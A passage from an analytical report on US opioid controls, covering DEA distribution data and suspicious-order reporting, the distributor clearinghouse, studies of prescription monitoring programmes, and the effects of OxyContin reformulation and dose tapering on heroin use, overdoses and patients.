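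Some distributors, however, asked pharmacies for a list of everything they had dispensed, as Masters' procedure required. A pharmacy that buys 8,000 tablets from one distributor and dispenses 32,000 must be getting the rest elsewhere. In the worst known cases, such as Sav-Rite's, a distributor could see the problem from its own figures alone.

### How the data became public

For years DEA published ARCOS totals by area, without naming the pharmacies or their suppliers. The detailed records came out because local governments sued the opioid industry. In 2018 DEA gave the data to the plaintiffs' lawyers under a court order that kept it secret.

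The Washington Post and HD Media, which owns the Charleston Gazette-Mail in West Virginia, asked several of the counties for the data under public records laws. DEA objected that publication could harm its investigations, and the companies that it would expose commercial secrets. The trial judge in Ohio sided with DEA and the companies. In June 2019 the Sixth Circuit ruled that he should not have forbidden all disclosure, and in July he released the records for 2006 to 2012. The records for 2013 and 2014 came out later.

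The Post counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets from 2006 through 2012, or about 36 a year for every American. The yearly total grew by half over that period, from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. West Virginia received the most per person. Six companies distributed three quarters of the tablets: McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen, and the pharmacy chains Walgreens, CVS and Walmart, which supplied their own stores.

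Most of the tablets were generic, and Purdue made only about 3 percent of them. That figure understates Purdue's role because it counts a strong OxyContin tablet the same as a weak hydrocodone one. It also excludes any effect Purdue's marketing had on doctors' willingness to prescribe other companies' opioids.

The Post published the data in a form anyone could search by county or pharmacy. Economists also used it, including Janssen and Zhang, who compared independent and chain pharmacies. The records don't show which tablets were diverted, because they end with delivery to the pharmacy. But outsiders could soon use them to rank pharmacies, distributors and counties, and DEA could have done the same while the shipments were still going on.

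### A central database and a lookup tool

The SUPPORT Act of 2018 required DEA to build a central database of suspicious orders. DEA opened it in October 2019 as SORS Online. Filing a report there satisfies a company's duty to notify both DEA headquarters and the field office. Companies that use it must give a reason for each report. When GAO reviewed the system soon afterwards, most companies could still report by e-mail, fax or telephone, so an investigator with a lead had to search several systems and offices.

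The Act also required DEA to let distributors see how much of a drug their customers were buying from other suppliers. DEA had offered a basic tool for this since February 2018, and it released a better one a year later. A distributor could look up a pharmacy and see how many companies had supplied it in the past six months and how much each had sold. The Act makes distributors responsible for reviewing this information and lets DEA consider its availability when deciding whether to bring a case, which makes it harder for a distributor to claim it didn't know what a customer was buying elsewhere.

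At first, the tool let a distributor with thousands of customers look up only one pharmacy at a time, and each company had a single login. By May 2021, DEA had fixed all the limitations that GAO identified, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

The tool would have exposed the pharmacy with four distributors, but only after a delay, because it relies on distributors' reports to ARCOS. If all four report quarterly, their shipments from early January may not appear until April. By then the pharmacy could have bought 96,000 tablets.

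GAO asked the industry whether DEA should share suspicious orders in real time. Two distributors saw some value in it, but most of the companies and trade associations did not. They pointed out that each distributor defines a suspicious order differently, so an alert from one would mean little to another. They also doubted that DEA could review orders quickly enough, since distributors often ship on the day an order arrives. These groups have a stake in the matter, but their first objection is sound for alerts. It doesn't apply to quantities, because a figure such as 8,000 tablets means the same thing to every distributor.

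DEA has also improved its own analysis. In February 2021 it introduced a platform that identifies geographic trends and unusual sales of opioids and stimulants, and it began sending leads to field staff through an automated portal. GAO has closed all four of its recommendations as implemented, which is good evidence that DEA built the tools GAO wanted but doesn't establish that investigators now reach suspicious pharmacies any sooner.

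### The rule on suspicious orders

The inspector general also wanted DEA to define "suspicious order" more precisely and to specify what a report must contain. Distributors wanted this too. Their trade association urged DEA in October 2019 to finish its reporting guidance, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Inspector general examines DEA's role in opioid epidemic*.

In November 2020, DEA proposed a rule that would have given distributors two options when an order raised suspicion. They could refuse the order and report it, or investigate for up to seven days and ship it only if they resolved every suspicion. The rule would have settled the argument over whether DEA's regulations require distributors to hold suspicious orders. It would also have required distributors to send all reports to the central database through SORS Online, instead of letting them fax reports to the local office.

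Four years later DEA had still not issued a final version. DEA's (2026) list of regulatory actions for June to mid-November 2026 doesn't include one either. It does include a 29 July notice titled "Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances", with a 60-day comment period. Agencies normally use such notices to ask for comments on existing or planned paperwork, and the notices don't change the rules by themselves. The rule remains a proposal unless DEA finished it between early 2025 and May 2026.

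### The clearinghouse

The national settlement with McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen provides for the most ambitious fix, a shared database called the clearinghouse. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel, made up of distributors and states, describes the plan in *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse* (2022), an invitation to contractors.

The three companies would report their sales daily or almost daily, whereas ARCOS receives reports quarterly or monthly. The data would cover Schedules II to V, including tramadol, alprazolam and carisoprodol. Distributors would also report pharmacies they had dropped or turned away over concerns about controlled drugs. If such a system had existed in 2007, H.D. Smith might have learned why Sav-Rite suddenly needed a new supplier.

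A distributor would see a pharmacy's total orders from all the companies taking part, but not what any one competitor had sold. In the illustration, it needs to know that the pharmacy got another 24,000 tablets elsewhere, but not who shipped them. Blinding the data this way lets competitors share warnings without revealing their sales to each other.

In a later phase, the clearinghouse might also set universal thresholds, check each order before shipment, and tell the distributor whether to ship, hold or block it. Only this phase would reliably stop the four shipments, because the clearinghouse could compare 32,000 tablets with a single limit. But one faulty threshold would then affect a pharmacy's orders from every participating distributor, leaving its patients with fewer alternatives.

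The plan also requires only the three largest distributors to take part at the start. Other wholesalers, and chains that supply their own stores, would join later, if at all. A pharmacy that bought from two of the three and from two regional wholesalers would appear to be buying only 16,000 tablets.

It is unclear how much of this system exists. AmerisourceBergen told pharmacies to expect the clearinghouse about a year after the settlement took effect. The panel planned to start the first phase in November 2023 and, tentatively, the checks on orders in November 2025. In August 2024, McKesson still wrote on its website that the clearinghouse "will be used" to collect data. That page may have been out of date, but neither it nor the panel's plan is evidence that the system has stopped an order.

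The clearinghouse may also be harder for outsiders to check than ARCOS. All its data is confidential, and if an outsider requests it, the distributors normally get at least ten days' notice so they can go to court to block its release.

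## Did recording every prescription reduce misuse and deaths?

A patient who gets oxycodone prescriptions from six doctors can show up in the records of state prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), but not in DEA's ARCOS data, which end at the pharmacy.

### From the pharmacy counter to the doctor's screen

When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it sends the state a record of the patient, the prescriber, the drug, the quantity and the date. Before prescribing, a doctor can look up the patient's history. If it shows several prescribers or a very large supply, the doctor has a reason to ask questions or refuse.

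This only works if pharmacies report promptly. Until July 2012, Kentucky gave them seven days, so a patient could fill a prescription on Monday and see three more doctors by Friday before it appeared in the records. Kentucky then cut the limit to one day.

States also had different rules about who could search the records. The earliest programmes used carbon copies and mainly served police investigations. When the databases moved online, some states still barred doctors from searching them. Others let doctors look up current patients but not prospective ones, although a doctor knows least about a new patient. Some states later let doctors delegate the search to staff such as medical assistants.

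A state's database generally covers only prescriptions written and filled in that state, so a patient could avoid it by crossing state lines. Kentucky began exchanging records with Ohio in 2011 and soon added other states, but most states' databases then had little or no connection to each other.

Doctors in a voluntary programme can choose whether to search the prescription records. A must-access law requires them to search before prescribing, at least in some circumstances. A programme that sends unsolicited alerts contacts a patient's doctors or pharmacies when its records show a worrying pattern, even if nobody has searched. Some states used such alerts and others made them illegal.

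### Databases that few doctors opened

Most doctors didn't search the prescription databases when doing so was voluntary. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) cites reports that a year after Florida's programme began, fewer than one in ten of the state's physicians had created a login. Rhode Island officials estimated that doctors there used the database for only 10 percent of prescriptions. Doctors complained about the paperwork and said a bare list of prescriptions was hard to interpret.

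This largely explains why early studies found little effect. If doctors check 10 percent of prescriptions and refuse one in ten of those, the programme prevents 1 percent of all prescriptions. That change is too small to notice among everything else that affects prescribing in a state.

The early studies also tended to treat all programmes alike. For example, *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality* (Li, Brady and colleagues, 2014) compared periods when states had a PDMP with periods when they did not, from 1999 to 2008. Such a comparison counts a database that doctors could not search the same as one they used every day. Many studies also looked at average prescribing, which could stay almost the same even if doctor shoppers changed their behaviour, because they are a small minority of patients.

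### Ten states that made doctors look

Buchmueller and Carey studied the two kinds of law separately. Between 2007 and 2013, seventeen states set up voluntary programmes and ten introduced must-access rules, nine of them for a database that already existed. They used a 5 percent random sample of people with Medicare drug coverage, about 950,000 people in each half-year, and compared the change in each state that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that didn't.

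Voluntary programmes had no detectable benefit, even when the researchers allowed six months for the database to fill up. Must-access laws did better:

| Measure in each half-year | Change under a must-access law |
|---|---|
| Took any opioid | −2.4% |
| Had overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | −6% |
| Obtained more than seven months' supply | −5% |
| Used five or more prescribers | −8% |
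| Used five or more pharmacies | −16% |
| Had four or more "new patient" visits | −14% |
| Averaged more than 120 morphine milligram equivalents a day | no change |
| Had an opioid poisoning | no clear change |

The estimated decline for seven months' supply is less certain than the other declines. Buchmueller and Carey published the study in a journal in 2018 with the same main conclusion.

Several checks suggest that the laws caused these changes. The states had followed similar trends before the laws, and dropping any one of the ten hardly altered the results. The laws also had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which suggests that the results don't simply reflect a general change in prescribing.

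The wording of the law mattered too. In five states, including Kentucky and New York, doctors had to check the database even if they didn't suspect misuse. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio required a check only when they did. Louisiana's law covered only pain clinics, and Oklahoma's only methadone. The broad laws seemed to reduce excessive quantities the most, though the differences were not always statistically significant. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found a sharper contrast among privately insured working-age people, for whom only the broadest laws reduced opioid prescribing after emergency visits. Requiring a check only on suspicion leaves out patients whose doctors suspect nothing, even though the database is most useful in those cases.

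There is weak evidence that some patients responded to must-access laws by getting more of their opioids from prescribers in other states.

### Did fewer people die?

Must-access laws reduced doctor shopping but did not clearly reduce poisonings, even among people who had shopped for doctors before. This is disappointing because doctor shopping and poisoning are closely linked. In the Medicare data, half of the people who ever had an opioid poisoning had used five or more prescribers in at least one six-month period, compared with 18 percent of those who never had one.

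One possible reason is that only about 0.2 percent of opioid patients had a poisoning in a given half-year, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Another is that people who misused opioids got them elsewhere. Also, a third of the patients with more than seven months' supply had only one prescriber, so a search for patients with multiple prescribers would not have found them.

Research on deaths is no more conclusive. *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses* (Fink, Schleimer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten studies of whether introducing a PDMP changed the number of fatal overdoses. Three reported a decrease, six no change and one an increase. The review's summary describes this as low-strength evidence of a reduction, which is generous given that count. All six studies that found no change used data from all fifty states.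 Of the three that found a decrease, one covered only oxycodone deaths in Florida and the other two left out the states that had adopted PDMPs earliest. The study that found an increase did not properly adjust for existing differences between states.

Most of those studies again combine voluntary and mandatory programmes. Several studies that separate them have linked must-access laws to fewer overdose deaths. But Fink and colleagues judged the evidence on particular programme features largely insufficient too, and one of the better studies in their review found no change in opioid deaths under mandatory checks. The effect on doctor shopping is therefore much better established than any effect on deaths.

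### Information or hassle?

A must-access law gives doctors information but also an extra task. If the nuisance of logging in deters them from prescribing, the law could reduce prescriptions even with an empty database.

Kentucky is a good place to test this. From July 2012, doctors there had to search the state's prescription database before prescribing any Schedule II drug or any product containing hydrocodone, with a few exceptions, such as around surgery. Within months, the share of DEA-registered prescribers who had signed up to use the database rose from about a third to nearly 95 percent. Monthly searches rose from under 100,000 to more than 350,000.

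*Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) compared Kentucky with 34 states that had no mandate, using a private insurer's claims for emergency department visits from 2006 to 2016. It used emergency departments because patients there can't pick a lenient doctor. After Kentucky's mandate, the share of patients who filled an opioid prescription within three days of a visit fell by 2.3 percentage points, or almost 9 percent.

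The researchers then split patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. For a patient who hadn't, the database contains nothing that would put a doctor off, so any decline must come from the hassle of searching. For a patient who had, the decline combines hassle and information. Subtracting one from the other isolates the effect of information:

3.5 points (recent opioids) − 1.5 points (no recent opioids) = 2.0 points.

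About 38 percent of the Kentucky patients had recently taken opioids. Information therefore explains 0.38 × 2.0 ≈ 0.8 points of the total 2.3-point decline, or about a third. In the researchers' full model, information accounts for 31 percent of the decline and hassle for 69 percent.

The hassle of searching was fairly well targeted. Prescribing fell by 16 percent for headaches, sprains and low back pain, which usually don't call for an opioid, but did not fall significantly for fractures and kidney stones, which usually do. Doctors apparently still searched when a patient clearly needed the drug. They also used what they found, since prescribing fell by about 20 percent for patients who had recently used three or more prescribers or pharmacies.

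*How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* (Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, 2020) compared Kentucky with Indiana and found that many doctors who had rarely prescribed opioids stopped altogether. This also suggests that hassle deterred doctors, because one who writes only a handful of opioid prescriptions a year may not think it worth registering.

The split between hassle and information assumes that hassle deters doctors equally from prescribing to both groups of patients with similar diagnoses, and it counts as hassle any decline that occurred because doctors felt watched. The law that introduced the mandate also tightened the rules for pain clinics, and several closed. Prescribing in Kentucky was already falling, and without an adjustment for that trend the estimated effect more than doubles, to 5.2 points. The claims data contain no measure of pain, so they can't show whether patients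 who went without opioids were worse off. Alpert and colleagues published the final version of the study in 2024, but its data end before fentanyl deaths peaked.

### A form in three copies

Triplicate programmes, an older kind of monitoring, involved much more work than a database search. A doctor had to write each prescription for a Schedule II drug on a special state form with three copies. The doctor kept one copy and gave the patient the other two. The pharmacy kept one of those and sent the other to the state, which used the copies to look for irregular prescribing.

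California introduced the first such programme in 1939. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had triplicate programmes. Doctors had to obtain the forms in advance and store their copies for years. In 2001, only 57.6 percent of California's physicians had requested any forms, so the rest could not prescribe Schedule II opioids.

For *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) obtained Purdue documents from lawsuits and investigations in Florida, Washington and West Virginia. Before launching OxyContin, Purdue commissioned focus groups with doctors. Doctors in triplicate states disliked the paperwork and the idea of the government questioning their judgement, and few expected to prescribe the drug. The focus group report recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate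 states".

Purdue launched OxyContin nationwide, so the researchers could not compare places with and without it. Instead they compared states with more and less exposure:

effect of greater exposure = change in deaths in other states − change in deaths in triplicate states

This comparison is valid if death rates in the two groups would have followed parallel trends had Purdue not launched OxyContin. The trends were similar from 1983 to 1995, when the triplicate states had somewhat more overdose deaths. Soon after 1996 the other states overtook them, and deaths there grew much faster for two decades.

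In 2000, distributors shipped more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states. Hydrocodone shipments per person were almost identical in the two groups. Most hydrocodone products were in Schedule III at the time, so doctors could prescribe them without the triplicate form. If OxyContin shipments were lower in the triplicate states because people there wanted fewer opioids, hydrocodone shipments should have been lower there too.

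Alpert and colleagues (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2022) estimate that states without triplicate programmes when OxyContin was launched would have had 34 percent fewer drug overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had had such programmes.

All five states had dropped their triplicate forms by 2004, but the difference in deaths persisted. The researchers attribute this mainly to marketing. Purdue's sales staff concentrated on doctors who already prescribed many opioids, so a state with few such doctors in 1996 would continue to get fewer visits. Evidence from Indiana and Michigan supports this explanation. Both had abolished their forms in 1994, and OxyContin use and overdose deaths rose there much as they did in states that had never used the forms.

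However, the evidence from Indiana and Michigan doesn't separate the effect of marketing from the effect of the forms. In the five triplicate states, the forms kept sales staff away and made doctors reluctant to prescribe at the same time, when the drug launched. The researchers had no state-level figures for Purdue's early marketing, so they relied on the company's documents and on its payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, which were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in the other states.

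The study also rests on only five states, four of them very large. The researchers used statistical methods suited to so few states and found that randomly chosen groups of states rarely showed an effect as large. Still, over a longer period, it is more likely that something else separated the two groups, such as when illicit fentanyl arrived. The estimate is for states that already had the forms when a heavily marketed drug was launched. A state that introduced them in 2010, when doctors were already used to prescribing OxyContin, could not have expected the same benefit.

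### Who else can see the records

A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) holds the prescription records of millions of people not suspected of wrongdoing, including records of drugs that reveal a psychiatric condition or an addiction. Oregon let investigators see these records only with a court order based on probable cause. The DEA instead used administrative subpoenas, which it can issue without a judge's approval.

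Oregon sued, and several patients and a doctor joined the case. They argued that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, required DEA to get a warrant. A trial judge agreed in 2014. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. DEA* (2017). It held that the Controlled Substances Act overrides Oregon's requirement for a court order. It also held that the patients and the doctor lacked standing to ask for a warrant requirement, so it did not decide the constitutional question.

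The ruling means that a state can't promise its residents that federal investigators will need a judge's permission to see PDMP records. Investigators can identify a pill mill doctor far more quickly from these records than through undercover visits. But doctors know that investigators may read them, and this can influence what they prescribe to patients who need high doses.

### Scoring patients

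Many PDMPs now do more than list prescriptions. Bamboo Health's NarxCare program gives each patient several three-digit scores, including one for overdose risk. The law professor Jennifer Oliva criticises the program in *Dosing Discrimination*. She writes that its formula is a trade secret and that its risk indicators include the number of prescribers, cash payment, the distance a patient travels, criminal history and sexual trauma.

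The first three are among the red flags that pharmacists look for, and the Medicare data confirm that using many prescribers is associated with poisoning. Oliva objects that these red flags are also associated with poverty and complicated illness. For example, a patient in a rural area may have to drive a long way to see a specialist. Using a record of sexual trauma is harder to defend, because it penalises patients, mostly women, for having been victims of a crime and sought treatment.

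Oliva also argues that nobody outside the company has shown that the scores predict misuse. Even an accurate score would produce many false alarms, because poisoning is rare. Take 10,000 opioid patients, of whom 20 will have a poisoning in the next six months, the rate in the Medicare data. Suppose a score flags 80 percent of those 20 patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It then flags

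16 + 998 = 1,014 patients,

and fewer than 2 percent of them will have a poisoning in that time. Misuse is more common than poisoning, so a score meant to detect it would do better, but the same problem remains.

A defender of the scores could reply that doctors don't have to follow them, and that a flag can prompt a conversation or a prescription for an overdose antidote. Doctors should use a score this imprecise in that way. Oliva doubts that they feel free to disregard a high score, because the DEA may later ask why they prescribed opioids to that patient. She wants the Food and Drug Administration to regulate the software as a medical device, which would require evidence that it is safe and effective.

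### Which features mattered?

Faster reporting did little by itself. Buchmueller and Carey looked at states without must-access laws, twenty of which had started requiring pharmacies to report more often, and found no significant reduction in misuse. Letting staff search on a doctor's behalf made no significant difference either. But Fink and colleagues found studies that linked updates at least once a week to fewer overdoses, so faster reporting may matter more where doctors consult the database.

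Sending doctors unsolicited alerts may be a good substitute for making them search prescription records. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, a review of research, describes a randomised trial with 754 American patients who had each used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. For half of the patients, researchers had prescription claims and a letter of advice sent to their doctors. Over the following year, the number of prescribers fell by 24 percent more in that group than in the other, and the number of opioid prescriptions fell by 15 percent more. The trial did not measure overdoses, but random assignment makes it stronger evidence on prescribing than any comparison between states.

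The evidence is strongest for requiring doctors to consult the prescription records, but it is less clear that the information in them explains most of the benefit. This matters for efforts to build PDMPs into the electronic health records that doctors already use. If a patient's history appears automatically, more doctors will see it, but they will no longer have to make an effort before prescribing an opioid for a sore back. The Kentucky researchers warn that this could weaken the mandates, although they also cite a study that found fewer opioid deaths in states that had integrated the two systems.

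## What did tighter control cost patients, and where did other users turn?

A doctor who finds five other prescribers in a patient's record can refuse to prescribe more opioids. But the patient may still be addicted and may buy heroin instead. Patients who never misused their medicine can also lose it when doctors, pharmacies and distributors become more cautious.

The effects on patients and on other users are hard to measure because so many controls tightened at about the same time. The best evidence on heroin comes from a change that Purdue, the manufacturer of OxyContin, made to the drug. On 5 August 2010 it stopped shipping the original tablet, without public notice, and four days later it began shipping only a version that turned gummy when crushed. The price stayed the same and the new tablet relieved pain just as well when swallowed whole, so the change mainly affected people who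 crushed OxyContin to snort or inject it.

### From OxyContin to heroin

Purdue changed the tablet everywhere at once, which left no unaffected state for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how much OxyContin misuse they had before the change. They used a national household survey from 2004 to 2009, in which the share of people reporting nonmedical use of OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. In simplified form, they estimated

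heroin death rate = state's usual level + national change that year + effect × earlier misuse

for each year from 1999 to 2013. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, the effect should be near zero before the change and positive after it.

Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had similar heroin death rates. After OxyContin was reformulated that year, misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been most common, and heroin deaths rose fastest in the states with the most earlier misuse. A state where earlier misuse was one standard deviation above average had about 0.57 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 than an average state, a large difference given the baseline rate of 1.06.

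Deaths from prescription opioids may have fallen in the same states, but the estimates were imprecise. The researchers found no significant change in overdose deaths from all drugs by 2013. They also estimate that the new tablet caused as much as 80 percent of the national growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. That figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it requires predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists.

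One objection is that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but argue that this can't explain why the trend turned so sharply in 2010.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly data to date the change in heroin deaths more precisely. They tested each month as a possible break in the trend, and September 2010, the month after the switch to reformulated OxyContin, fit best. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a downturn in shipments at that time, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation.

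They also divided states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the switch. Heroin deaths grew most in states that were high on both measures, and growth in combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids didn't slow there. In states with high oxycodone use but few heroin deaths, combined deaths grew more slowly. The new tablet may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to get.

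Evans and colleagues could not rule out that, nationally, one heroin death replaced each prescription opioid death prevented. They summarise this as one-for-one replacement, but their result is also consistent with a modest net benefit or a modest net harm.

### How much switching cancels the benefit?

Even if most people who give up the tablets never touch heroin, the deaths among those who do can outweigh the lives saved. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 percent of people who misuse pain medicines die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. Suppose everyone who gives up tablets either switches to heroin or stops using opioids, and let s be the share who switch. Deaths fall only if

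s × 0.5 < 0.15, or s < 0.30.

Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users about how they had responded to the new tablet. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had switched to heroin, or about 23 percent of the whole sample. That is close to the break-even share, which would drop to 15 percent if fentanyl doubled the death rate among heroin users to 1 percent.

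This calculation is rough. People who crushed OxyContin probably ran a higher risk than the average person misusing pain medicine, which would raise the break-even share. The survey was also small, and some people who kept using tablets or moved to another drug don't fit the two groups in the calculation.

### A detour through another tablet

Some users moved to a different prescription opioid first. Opana ER was a strong time-release tablet made by Endo, and people could still crush it in 2010. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) used shipment records by brand to show that Opana ER use roughly doubled in the 18 months after the OxyContin change. Nationally, the increase offset about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin. It offset almost all of the fall in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3 percent in New Hampshire, Maine and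 Hawaii.

Endo released its own crush-resistant tablet in February 2012. Heroin deaths then rose further in states where Opana ER had become popular. Graham and colleagues estimate that if people had been unable to switch to Opana ER from 2010, heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33 percent less between 2009 and 2016. That estimate comes from a discussion paper and depends on what people would have done without Opana ER, since some might have turned to heroin sooner. The shipment figures are stronger evidence that changing one product moved a good deal of demand to its nearest legal substitute.

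### Fentanyl and the long run

The early studies end just as illicit fentanyl began to spread. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extends the same kind of comparison to 2017 and finds that the harm had grown. Deaths from synthetic opioids began rising faster in 2013 in states with higher rates of earlier OxyContin misuse. By 2017, a state one standard deviation above the average on that measure had 4.5 more of these deaths per 100,000 people and 1.3 more cocaine deaths, mostly ones that also involved a synthetic opioid.

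Total overdose deaths now also rose, by 4.7 per 100,000 for the same difference in exposure. Powell and Pacula think the new tablet enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers met the extra demand by adding cheap fentanyl to heroin and later to other drugs. People who had never misused OxyContin could then die from cocaine contaminated with fentanyl.

Their national estimate implies that the new tablet raised the overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling what the rate would otherwise have been. Like the 80 percent figure for heroin, this estimate relies on a hypothetical country with no earlier OxyContin misuse. It also implies that overdose deaths would have declined after 2010 without the new tablet, which the researchers say may be a sign of extrapolating too far.

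Over a longer period, other differences between the states are more likely to have affected deaths. Fentanyl traffickers may have reached some states first for reasons unrelated to OxyContin, such as their existing routes and the type of heroin sold there. Powell and Pacula controlled for general misuse of pain relievers and found that the extra deaths were specific to places with OxyContin misuse. That makes a coincidence less likely, but the evidence that the new tablet increased heroin deaths by 2013 is still stronger than the evidence on how many fentanyl deaths it caused by 2017.

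### Did closing clinics or checking databases do the same?

Florida shut its pill mills at about the same time as Purdue changed the tablet, so the clinics' customers also needed another supply. Evans and colleagues identified states whose residents had been using Florida's clinics by how often those residents were treated in Florida hospitals because of opioids. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, heroin deaths grew by a factor of 4.5 in those states and 3.5 elsewhere. They conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states that had used Florida's clinics. The best-fitting break in the trend in those states came in October 2011, when all parts of Florida's new law had taken effect, which is some evidence that the closures pushed people to heroin. In Florida, though, the rise in heroin deaths by 2012 was much smaller than the fall in deaths from prescription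 opioids.

There is less evidence that state prescription databases (PDMPs) caused a similar shift. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths followed almost the same path in states that had a PDMP before 2010 and states that adopted one later. But that comparison provides little evidence about must-access laws, because doctors could ignore many of the early databases. Powell and Pacula cite two studies that found some sign of users moving to illegal drugs after states adopted PDMPs, and several others that found fewer overdoses under stronger programmes.

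The difference may lie in whom each control affected. The new OxyContin tablet took the drug away from people who were already crushing it. Much of the effect of Kentucky's mandatory checks was on patients with a headache or a sore back who had not recently taken opioids, and patients who never start on opioids have no reason to look for heroin.

### Patients on long-term opioids

In 2016 the CDC published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day, and either to avoid raising it to 90 or to carefully justify doing so. It also recommended tapering, or gradually reducing the dose, when the harms outweighed the benefits. The advice was voluntary and left the decision to the doctor.

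Some states and health systems turned a dose threshold, meant to make doctors pause before increasing a dose, into a limit. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* describes strict dose caps that allowed few exceptions, whatever the individual patient's risk. The threshold became a reason to reduce the doses of people who had taken more for years.

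A patient who has been stable for ten years on 270 units a day, or six 30-milligram oxycodone tablets, would have to give up two thirds of the dose to get down to 90 units. Cutting 10 percent of the original dose each week would take just under seven weeks. Cutting the same amount each month would take nearly seven months and give the body much longer to adjust.

Tapering was becoming more common even before the guideline. Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues (2019), in *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, studied about 100,000 insured Americans. Doctors reduced the doses of 10.5 percent of them in 2008 and 22.4 percent in 2017. Nearly a fifth of the patients who tapered at some point had their dose cut by more than 10 percent a week.

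Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, then examined what happened to such patients later. They used insurance claims for 19,377 people who had taken a steady dose of at least 50 units a day for a year before a reduction of 15 percent or more. The researchers compared each patient with themselves, before the taper and in the second year after it began. They left out the first year because earlier work had already linked it to higher risk, and they expected the second year to be safer than the period before the taper. It was more dangerous:

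| Emergency visits or hospital stays per 100 patients a year | Before the taper | Second year after it began |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Overdose, withdrawal or alcohol intoxication | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Mental health crisis | 3.0 | 4.4 |

A mental health crisis here means a visit or stay mainly for depression or anxiety, or for self-harm or a suicide attempt. After statistical adjustment, crises were 52 percent more frequent and overdoses 40 percent more frequent than before the taper. Among patients who had started on at least 300 units a day, crises were two and a half times as frequent.

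Comparing patients with themselves accounts for stable differences such as sex or a long history of illness, but not for things that changed over time. A doctor may have cut the dose because the patient's drinking or depression was getting worse, and the claims don't record the reason. The method also selects patients who had just had a year of steady prescriptions, which may have been an unusually calm year. Fenton and colleagues partly addressed this by adding patients whose doses had stayed the same, and tapering was still associated with more overdoses and crises.

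In the same study, patients who had stopped opioids completely by the second year had no clear increase in overdoses, but those who were back near their original dose had almost twice as many as before. This doesn't fit the idea that a lower dose is itself the danger. A failed taper may have left the second group less stable, or they may have been sicker all along.

The claims data also don't show whether a patient wanted the taper or a doctor or state rule imposed it, so the study doesn't measure the effect of forced tapering separately. It is reasonable to suspect that forced reductions are harder on patients, but these data don't show by how much.

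Other large studies differ on who is at risk. *Comparative Effectiveness* covered 199,836 patients on stable long-term treatment with no evidence of misuse. Tapering was associated with a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide compared with keeping the dose steady, but stopping abruptly showed no significant difference. That is odd, because patients who stopped abruptly should fare worse if fast reductions cause the harm.

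*Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* looked at people who had only recently begun long-term treatment at higher doses. Starting a taper within three months was associated with fewer overdoses over the following year, and the risk was about 60 percent lower when the initial dose reduction was 20 to 40 percent. According to the paper, no known research has reported a clinically significant worsening of pain after tapering. This counts in favour of lower doses, although many patients report worse pain and insurance claims contain no measure of it.

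These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how long someone has taken the drug. A dose limit could prevent overdoses among new patients but cause them among people who have depended on opioids for ten years. Many of the rules that followed the 2016 guideline didn't distinguish enough between these groups.

CDC revised the guideline in November 2022 and removed the numerical dose limits from the recommendations, though the supporting text still discusses 50 units. It also warned against treating the advice as an inflexible standard. For patients already on higher doses, it told doctors to weigh the risks of continuing against those of tapering, and to make any taper slow, at 10 percent a month or less for patients who had taken opioids for a year or longer. It advised against stopping abruptly unless there were signs of a life-threatening problem. But the revision couldn't repeal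 state laws or insurers' rules that had copied the earlier limits, or undo tapers that had already happened.

### Pharmacies that reach their threshold

Even when a doctor is willing to prescribe, the patient's pharmacy may have no tablets. The national settlement forbids the three largest distributors from warning a pharmacy that it is nearing its threshold, so an honest pharmacist may learn of the limit only when a delivery fails to arrive, too late to plan for patients who need a refill that week.

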